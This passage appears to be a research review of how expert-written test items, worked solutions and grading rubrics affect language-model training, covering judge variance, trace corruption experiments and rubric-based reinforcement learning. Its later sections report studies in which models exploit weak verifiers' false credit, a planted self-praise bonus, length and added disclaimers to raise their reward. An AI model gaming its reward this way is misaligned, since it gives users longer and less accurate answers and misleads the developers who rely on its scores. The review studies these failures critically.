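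Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar limit for judges, the language models that grade other models' answers. Anand split the variance in 350,000 judgments among models, items, judges and their interactions, then calculated reliability, the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, reliability with one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items the test had. When Anand included only the six current judges, the limit rose to about 0.80.

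The same algebra applies to a test written by one person. If real differences between models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the interaction between model and writer has a standard deviation of 5, the test's reliability can be at most 100/(100 + 25), or 0.80. With four writers, the maximum rises to 0.94.

Other studies divide the variance differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. For MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between items within a category accounted for 72.2%, and interactions between items and models for another 10.5%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats models and prompts as sources of error.

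None of these studies separates any effect of the item writer from the effects of the item itself. Knowing who wrote each item would not be enough to do this, because a chemist and a historian also write about different subjects. Researchers could give 20 writers in one field the same 10 learning objectives, have each write an item for every objective, and run several models on all 200 items.

### Strict and lenient graders

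Some graders also consistently give lower marks than others for the same work. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade essays from a Brazilian national exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, yet all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because it stays the same if a grader takes 100 points off every essay.

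If one grader marks every model and is harsher than other graders by a constant amount, comparisons between the models don't change. The harshness still matters when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark, or when different graders mark different models. In reinforcement learning, comparing each attempt with the average for the same item also removes a constant penalty. But if a grader is strict only about missing caveats, for example, attempts with caveats score higher than the others, and the model learns to add them.

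A reviewer's strictness can also affect which items pass review. In *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), 221 language-education practitioners rated the tasks and grading criteria of a language-teaching benchmark. Stable differences in strictness between raters accounted for 27–33% of the variance in ratings, so a borderline item might pass with one reviewer and fail with another.

### Writers who draft with a language model

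Some item writers work with a language model, with or without permission. Edgell and colleagues openly used AI to help people draft tasks for L2-Bench in batches of up to 144. Experts reviewed and revised each batch, and their feedback shaped the next. Feedback on one batch can improve hundreds of later tasks, but it also spreads the reviewers' preferences through them. A ban doesn't ensure independent writing, since the retail specialist secretly asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help.

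When many writers draft with the same model, their work can look like that of a much smaller pool. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to get varied judgments by prompting a model to imitate individual experts, using their writing, including their PhD dissertations. The imitations varied little. Models from different companies differed more from one another than models from the same company did. The task was to label text, so the result is only indirect evidence about item writing, but it suggests that telling a model whose style to use may not restore the variety of a real pool.

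To include shared drafting in the effective number of items, we need a second correlation, between items by different writers. If it is r, the formula becomes

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)r)

In the earlier example, an r of just 0.02 reduces the effective number from 735 to about 47, because every item is now correlated with the other 2,499. Adding writers wouldn't help much if they all used the same drafting model, but using several unrelated models or having experts write the first draft themselves probably would. A shared drafting model could also give related models an advantage in a comparison if its phrasing resembles their own.

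### Whether training replaces personal quirks with a house style

Data companies can reply that this evidence comes from loosely supervised crowd workers, whereas their specialists are trained, follow detailed guidelines and have their work reviewed. Sunkavalli's study offers some support for this. On English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the eleven language models spread over 15–33% of it. After correcting for the larger spread expected from eleven graders than from two, Sunkavalli still found the models' differences to be 8 to 15 times as large. If training can make graders this consistent, it can probably make item writers more consistent too. The weak effects in MNLI also suggest that writer bias isn't inevitable.

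Writers can be consistent because they share a habit. Suppose 100 untrained writers each shift a model's score by about 5 points, up or down, independently of one another. These shifts mostly cancel out, so the average shift is typically about 0.5 points. Training the writers then cuts each personal shift to 1 point but teaches them all a habit that adds 2 points. The writers now agree much more closely, but their average shift has grown from about 0.5 points to about 2.

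The crowd workers in Parmar and colleagues' study picked up shared habits from a handful of examples. Specialists may resist this better because they know more ways to ask about their field, but they also have more reason to conform, since reviewers decide whether they get paid. It is not yet known whether their items end up less biased or only more uniformly biased. Training and testing a model on items from different writers at the same company can't settle this. A second test would need items from an organisation with different guidelines, examples and reviewers.

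To prevent a house style from forming, Parmar and colleagues suggest that companies keep a growing pool of varied items and show each writer a different random sample, rather than giving everyone the same few examples. Writers may still copy what they see, but they will copy different things, so their habits will partly cancel out.

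## What models take from worked solutions written by experts

A worked solution shows how an expert reached an answer, so it could teach a model more than an answer key can. It also contains the expert's stock phrases and favourite layout, and it leaves out steps the expert thought too obvious to write down. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the style and the omissions along with the reasoning.

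### The loss on a worked solution

Let x be a question and y₁, y₂, ..., y_T the pieces of text in its solution. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + ... + log p(y_T | x, y₁, ..., y_T−1)]

Each p is the probability the model assigns to the expert's next piece of text, given the question and everything the expert wrote before it. A piece adds nothing to the loss if p is 1, and it adds more as p gets smaller.

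An expert might explain the repaired chlorpheniramine item like this: "Recall that chlorpheniramine blocks H1 receptors. Acid secretion depends on H2 receptors, so it continues." The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one piece. The last column, 1 − p, is how strongly the loss pushes up the model's raw score for that word.

| Word | Role in the solution | Probability before training | Loss | Push |
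| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Starts a stock phrase | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| that | Completes the phrase | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H1 | Says what the drug blocks | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| H2 | Supplies the decisive fact | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| continues | Gives the conclusion | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The loss depends on how unexpected a word is, not on how much the argument needs it. Training therefore adjusts the model more strongly towards "Recall" than towards "H2", although the solution would be just as good without "Recall". Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) object in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that this rule makes a model imitate every piece "with equal weight", whether it belongs to a valid step or a shortcut.

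If every solution starts with "Recall that", the model soon learns to predict the phrase, and further training on it has little effect. The words that determine the answer change from question to question, so they stay harder to predict. A model can therefore pick up an expert's phrasing long before it can supply the expert's facts, and writing in the style of a pharmacologist is weak evidence that it has learned any pharmacology.

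### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Researchers can find out what a model takes from solutions by damaging them before training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did this with 4,618 mathematics solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long solutions with checks and changes of direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of the set and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks.

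| Solutions used for training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| All with a wrong final answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

(The paper's own table gives 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.)

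Corrupting 70% of the digits lowered the model's score by 4.3 points, about a third of the 12.1 points it had gained from undamaged solutions. Shuffling the steps lowered the score by 10.2 points, more than four-fifths of the gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and that the content of individual steps hardly matters.

That claim is somewhat too strong. Changing digits leaves the words, the algebra and the plan of the solution intact, yet the model's performance collapsed when no digit was reliable. Shuffling disrupts the logic as well as the layout, because a shuffled solution uses results before deriving them. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. One of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem there moves the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

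A later result also complicates the claim about structure. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut about 20% of the text from the middle of model-written solutions. This raised the same Qwen model's average on three benchmarks from 73.5% to 75.2%, and two smaller models gained between one and two points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, deleting a third of the steps had lowered the score by 4 points. A single cut may do less harm because it breaks the argument in only one place, and the middle of these long solutions is often repeated checks and abandoned attempts.

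### Reasoning from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training mazes came with a correct path and a trace, a written record of the reasoning before the answer. The traces listed the steps of a standard search algorithm. The researchers then made a second training set in which each maze kept its own path but had another maze's trace.

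On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on matching traces solved 79.9%, the one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, and one trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. Evidently, a trace can help a model a great deal even if it doesn't describe how to solve the problem it is paired with.

The effect may not extend far beyond these small models. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which is about 20 times as large and had already been trained on general text. On four of five kinds of maze, it did worse after training on swapped traces than after training on paths alone. On one of these four, it solved 99.3% of mazes after training on matching traces, 78.2% after paths alone and 76.6% after swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because swapped traces still produced large gains over the model before this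 training, but the correct paths in the training data are enough to explain those gains.

In September 2026, some of the same researchers trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on arithmetic word problems whose every step a program can check (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*). On the longest problems in the training range, which take 15 operations, a model trained on matching traces was right 98.8% of the time. A model trained without traces was right 24.7% of the time, and one trained on swapped, irrelevant traces did slightly worse, at 19.9%.

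Milder damage did not lower the model's score. When the researchers scrambled the text of the first tenth of each trace's sentences, the model still got 98.5%, although none of the traces it wrote passed the program's check. So when each step depends on earlier results, a trace has to contain some information about the problem, but a reader may not be able to follow all of it.

### Human-written and model-written solutions

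Neither mazes nor synthetic word problems involve an expert's prose. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared human-written solutions with ones by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a model with 27 billion weights. They sorted the model's solutions by whether the final answer was right and fine-tuned smaller models on each set. These are the results for the two-billion-weight Gemma-2-2B:

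| Benchmark | Human-written, correct | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |

The researchers report each model's best score during training, which inflates all the scores. The two-point lead on MATH is also small for a test of 500 problems, but the 11-point lead on GSM8K is hard to dismiss.

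A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the four-course programmes that include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma counted the same three programmes three times and missed the other six, but still got the correct total of nine.

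Correct answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The small models could solve almost none of these puzzles before training. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on solutions with correct answers, but only 16% after training on solutions with wrong answers.

The human-written solutions in these benchmarks are fairly brief, so more detailed ones might have worked better. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and write out their thinking in great detail. The writers then revised the set three times. The second version added headings such as "But wait...", and the third added a section on simple special cases.

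Qwen2.5-32B solved between 3.9% and 5.5% of 256 competition problems on a typical attempt after training on any of the four versions of the human-written solutions. The first version worked better than any of the revisions. When the model was trained instead on 50 solutions by QwQ to the same training problems, it solved 19.3%. Du and colleagues think the human solutions worked less well because people write up a solution after they have solved the problem, so they often state conclusions before the steps that led to them.

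Mendes and colleagues add that experts write for readers who can fill in gaps. "Solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" is enough for a mathematician, but a model may need to write out the calculation to get it right. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on human solutions to 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Its scores on those problems rose, but its scores on other mathematics benchmarks fell below those it had before fine-tuning. The model fit the experts' solutions better but reasoned worse, which a developer who tested it only on the training problems would have missed.

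Training on polished solutions carries a further risk for models that already write long reasoning traces, because such solutions contain no false starts or corrections to imitate. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies how small reasoning models can stop writing out their reasoning altogether when fine-tuned on ordinary answers.

### Why model-written solutions work better

Li and colleagues think models learn to organise their thinking by trying something, checking it and going back if it fails. The visible signs of this process are not enough to improve scores. Du and colleagues' headings didn't help, and Li and colleagues found that removing every sentence with a word like "wait" from the solutions lowered the score by only 3.3 points. When they deleted two-thirds of the steps, the trained model used such words 45 times as often as the untrained one but scored slightly lower (53.5%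 against 54.2%). If models do learn a way to organise their thinking, it must lie in how one step depends on another.

Chandra and colleagues emphasise that a model learns more easily from text it could have written itself. Before training, Gemma-2-2B predicted model-written solutions to MATH problems with right answers better than it predicted the human solutions, with average losses of 0.57 and 0.86. They also had a model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. The larger Gemma-2-9B scored 37% on MATH after training on the paraphrases, compared with 30% for the originals and 34% for the best model-written set. *Hint Tuning* (2026) likewise found that models learned more from their own traces than from those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

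But closeness can't be the whole explanation. Chandra and colleagues also had a model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. These had a starting loss of 0.59, almost as low as that of the good ones, but Gemma-2-2B scored only 8% after training on them, less than half its score with human solutions. Li and colleagues also got the opposite result from *Hint Tuning*. Their Qwen model averaged 70% on five benchmarks after training on 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, but 61% after training on as many from QwQ, which belongs to the Qwen family. The two sets were compiled separately, though.

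The examples may instead elicit a skill the model already has. Du and colleagues brought Qwen2.5-32B to 17.1% with only 20 of QwQ's solutions, too few to teach much mathematics. Smaller Qwen models didn't improve in this way, perhaps because they had less skill to elicit. On olympiad problems, Li and colleagues found that one attempt by their fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before fine-tuning, so the model could already produce many of the right solutions.

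If training mostly elicits existing skills, the content of the solutions should matter most when the model lacks the skill. Countdown and the arithmetic problems fit this, but the small maze models don't, because they also started with no skills yet learned well from irrelevant traces.

Elicitation probably explains most of the gains in models that already know a lot of mathematics, and closeness helps explain why human solutions elicit so little. An expert's content should then matter more for a legal rule or drug interaction that is new to the model. These experiments can't confirm that, because they cover only mathematics, short programs and mazes, and use models much weaker than today's.

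### What counts as a good step

An expert can judge the steps of a model's own attempts instead of writing a solution for it to copy. The best-known collection of such judgments is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of new solutions. When this model chose among many attempts at each test problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

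To be labelled positive, a step had to be correct and reasonable. Neutral steps included ones that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. Whether a step is reasonable is partly a matter of taste, so a labeller may undervalue a valid approach that few people would take.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes another standard, which credits a step for improving the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Developers estimate that chance by letting the model continue many times from the same point, which takes a lot of compute. This standard gives little credit for correctly restating the question and can give a lot for an unjustified guess.

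Neither standard excludes test-taking tricks. On the original chlorpheniramine question, a labeller could reasonably mark the step that rules out the two synonymous options as positive, and that step also makes a correct guess more likely. A developer who wants labels to reward knowledge of pharmacology instead has to tell the labellers so.

Puduppully and colleagues' program is much stricter and requires each step to use exactly the quantities the problem prescribes. In one problem, two quantities both equal 21, so a step that adds the wrong one gives the right total but fails the check.

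With this rule, the researchers found that right answers became a less reliable sign of sound steps as problems got harder. For the model trained only on valid traces, 0.5% of right answers to problems with 15 operations came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 31.6% on problems with 23 operations, which were longer than any in training. About half of those invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, so a labeller who didn't compare each step with the problem would probably have passed them.

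### What expert solutions are still used for

Much of today's reasoning training uses neither worked solutions nor step labels. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published training methods for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 reward attempts mainly for their final answers. This avoids teaching the model an expert's prose style, but it gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit, including useless ones. The model also learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. When Yang and colleagues began training a model on olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of its groups of attempts had no successes.

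An expert's solution can help a model with very hard problems even if the model never copies it. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct one of its own failed attempts together with a human-written solution, and asked it to find the first wrong step and write a replacement. On 334 such problems, the model succeeded 0.07% of the time when it continued from the original step and 1.56% when it continued from the replacement. When it wrote the replacement without seeing the human solution, it succeeded only 0.17% of the time, so most of the improvement depended on the expert's work.

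The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own corrections before starting reinforcement learning. The combined training improved its accuracy on an olympiad benchmark by nearly 14%. The model learns little of the expert's phrasing this way, but it might learn to favor the expert's approach, because a model comparing its attempt with one reference solution may treat a valid step as an error if that solution doesn't include it.

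Mendes and colleagues use expert solutions more directly. They give the model an expert's solution, and it writes a longer version in its own style, filling in the skipped steps. Because the model has the expected result in advance, it sometimes forces a derivation to reach it. To discourage this, they changed the loss so that it still pulls the model towards what it would write given the full solution, but also pushes it away from what it would write given only the intermediate results.

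With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this method raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by up to 31%. It also works for proofs, which have no final answer for a simple program to check. The gain is much smaller for a single attempt. On a graduate-level science benchmark, for example, the models' first-attempt scores changed by about a point or less.

In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) train web-browsing agents on the actions from expert demonstrations but have the model write its own reasons for them. They found that training a reasoning model on reasons written in another style could make it worse. The model's own reasons suit it better, but they are made up to fit actions that someone else chose.

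These are academic methods, and the largest model any of the three teams trained had 14 billion weights. Leading developers rarely disclose what they do with the solutions they buy. Some solutions may serve only to check other parts of an item. For example, Toptal's engineers ran their solutions to test the grader, and reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam used solutions to judge an answer key.

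## How grading criteria become a reward, and what models learn from them

When a question has no single right answer, such as how to advise a patient, a developer can reward a model for meeting the criteria in an expert's rubric. This teaches models to meet more of the criteria. But in several experiments from 2026, the models' answers also got much longer, and other models that compared answers without seeing the rubric often preferred those written before training.

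### From criteria to an update

The verifier, here usually another language model, checks each of the model's answers to a question against each criterion and returns yes or no. A formula then combines the verdicts into one reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

R = [sum of w × g over desired features + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over faults] / sum of all |w|

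Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for faults, and g is 1 if the verifier finds the feature or fault in the answer and 0 otherwise. So an answer earns the weight of each desired feature it has and each fault it avoids, as a share of the total weight.

Suppose a rubric lists nine things a good answer should include and one error it should avoid, each with a weight of 1. A concise, correct answer includes five of the nine and avoids the error, so it earns (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. A long answer includes eight but makes the error, so it earns (8 + 0)/10 = 0.8.

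A widely used training algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 12 of 16 answers are like the concise one and 4 are like the long one, the average reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. Each long answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each concise one gets −0.6. Training therefore makes long answers with the error more likely, even if most physicians would prefer the concise ones.

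Dividing by the standard deviation means the advantages would be the same if the long answers had led by 0.02 instead of 0.2. A tiny reward for an easy addition can therefore affect training as strongly as a large one if the answers differ in nothing else. If all 16 answers contain the error, the penalty has no effect, just as a grader's constant harshness has no effect.

The rubric's writer could give the error more weight. In this example, the error would need a weight above 3, or more than a quarter of the total, for the concise answer to earn the higher reward.

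### How far physicians agree on HealthBench

Much of the research on rubric rewards uses HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. It has 5,000 conversations, most of them model-generated, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a Chinese benchmark. A typical conversation has 11 criteria. The UK government's documentation for *HealthBench* includes a sample conversation about insulin, in which the criterion "Explains indication for insulin therapy" is worth 5 points.

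HealthBench subtracts points for faults and divides the total by the positive points available. In the example above, the concise answer would score 5/9, or 0.56, and the long one (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78. HealthBench sets no minimum requirement, so an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the points elsewhere.

GPT-4.1 does the grading, and OpenAI checked its verdicts against physicians'. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. This is only moderate agreement, since 77% of all verdicts were "met", and two people voting at random at that rate would split on about 35%. By OpenAI's measure, physicians agreed with one another 55–75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often. The model is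 therefore roughly as good a grader as another physician, which is not a high standard given how often physicians disagree.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria another 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were much more likely to disagree when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no more likely when the medicine was uncertain. Writers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by supplying the missing facts, though missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variance. Where physicians would still disagree, a single verifier will tend to favor one verdict, and the model will learn that verdict.

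### Why developers took up rubric rewards

Much of the case for training on rubrics comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's responses against them. Compared with training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10, the best version achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

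A further experiment compared physician-written and model-written rubrics, using 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and another 1,000 for testing. In the versions that used rubrics, the verifier read the whole rubric and gave one mark.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Expert answers, by supervised fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
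| Model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics with reference answers | 35.9% |

The rubrics clearly helped, and the physicians' rubrics were no better than those a model derived from good answers. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the tests, so part of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning what that model accepts. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have fixed answers.

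One medical training item is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Six criteria, with a total weight of 22, require a formula, a dose, the calculation steps and similar content. The seventh, a "pitfall" with a weight of 1, penalises an answer that doesn't mention the risks of overcorrection, so meeting it also requires more content. An answer that met all seven and then gave dangerous advice about a different drug would still earn full reward.

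### When the verifier gives false credit

In May 2026, Mahmoud at Scale AI and several of the same researchers published the most detailed study so far of how such rewards go wrong. It separates verifier errors from gaps in the rubric.

To measure the verifier's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science ones. The stronger verifier agreed with it on 92% of both.

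Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three judges rejected.

| | Weak verifier, start of training | Weak verifier, end of training | Stronger verifier, whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The rise in medicine suggests that the model got better at exploiting its verifier's mistakes, but it could also come from a slowdown in real learning. Suppose the verifier wrongly gives credit for 40 new criteria in every interval. If the model also makes 60 real gains per interval early in training and only 20 later, the rejected share rises from 40% to 67%.

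Other results show that the false credit did harm. Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier reached 31.6%. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed a similar rise in false credit.

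The researchers also compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, the panel's members scored about 80, the stronger verifier 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. So a verifier can score only slightly lower on ordinary answers and still produce about seven times as many false credits in training, because training reinforces the answers it wrongly accepts.

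A language model sorted the false credits into three groups. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it credited an answer that gave a related idea or was just on the right topic. Scale AI requires human writers to make each criterion test exactly one thing, which should reduce the first kind of error.

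Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested cause and effect more directly by planting faults in a verifier. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, the small model Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus. On HealthBench, training with the ordinary reward raised the model's score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while adding the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1%. Few real verifiers are likely to have a fault this large.

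The model tended to find the bonus sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature. Good medical answers often have extra length and safety warnings, so a model may quickly learn that these increase the reward.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect verifier would have to apply the rubric as written. To study gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger verifier with answers from the original model. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same kinds of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

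The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The last column repeats the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
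| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.09 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics suggest an explanation. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of them. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other faults, had only 8.6%. A writer can easily list what a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer might mislead.

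During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which went from 26% to 60%. These are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the researchers followed the same question through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to have more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). The increase may therefore have come from the model making more claims rather than becoming more careless.

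The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. Judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. But model judges usually favour long answers, so some correction was reasonable.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with two other judges and a newer small model, Qwen3-4B. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and general dialogue. The medical result therefore seems fairly solid, but judges without a rubric can disagree too much for their preferences to serve as ground truth about quality.

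There are other reasons to be cautious about Mahmoud and colleagues' findings. They trained only small open models, once per set-up, mostly on machine-generated rubrics. Their evidence that presence criteria cause the decline is correlational, since they didn't train the same model on rubrics with a different balance. They also work for a company that sells rubrics and so has an interest in showing that rubric quality matters, though these results don't make its product look good.

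### Whether experts' rubrics have the same problem

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. If the single error in the earlier example had 22.5% of the weight, the long answer would still score slightly higher than the concise one, at 0.69 versus 0.66.

The effects were smaller in the experiment on HealthBench questions. By majority vote, excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of questions, and judges without it preferred the original on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics. But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated quality didn't see them, so the smaller drop in quality must be due to the kind of question, not the rubrics' balance.

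*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows that expert authorship of grading criteria isn't enough. Physicians wrote both the HealthBench criteria specific to each conversation and those that recur across conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After Qwen3-4B was trained on machine-generated medical rubrics, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the recurring ones. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the two recurring criteria for that case.

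Two teams have trained models directly on physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' model learned about as well from these as from machine-written rubrics, and Wang and colleagues' model gained 4.6 points on HealthBench without the planted bonus. But both teams measured medical quality with HealthBench's own criteria, so we can't tell from the results whether the answers became bloated or less accurate. A better test would be to train a model on physicians' rubrics and have other physicians compare its answers with the original model's, without knowing which was which.

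Experts may well produce the same imbalance if their instructions encourage it. Scale AI's rules require a list that covers every aspect of a perfect response. Such a list naturally consists mostly of things to include, and writers can penalize only the faults they foresee.

Length also matters when current models take tests with expert-written rubrics. A newer OpenAI benchmark, HealthBench Professional, introduced an adjusted score:

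adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

With the constant c, every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 7.8 points on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original HealthBench. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of score for two recent models, run without extended reasoning.

| | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
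| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |

The adjustment turns a tie into a nine-point lead on one test and reverses the order on the other. This doesn't show that either company trained its model on rubrics, and some of the extra text may be useful to patients. But differences in the unadjusted scores partly reflect how much the models write.

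### Stronger verifiers and earlier stopping

A stronger verifier is the most obvious remedy for false credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it kept the share of false credit low and reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. The remaining fall suggests that the rubric needs work too. A stronger verifier is also expensive to run, because it has to grade every answer at every training step.

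Developers can also stop training before the damage builds up, but they can't use a weak verifier's reward to decide when, since it tends to rise until training ends. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no verifier. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become under the model when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. With weak verifiers, it stopped narrowing around the time the panel's score peaked.

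The signal correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), but the panel used the rubric too. If the rubric rewards bloated answers, a narrowing gap only shows that the model has learned to write them.

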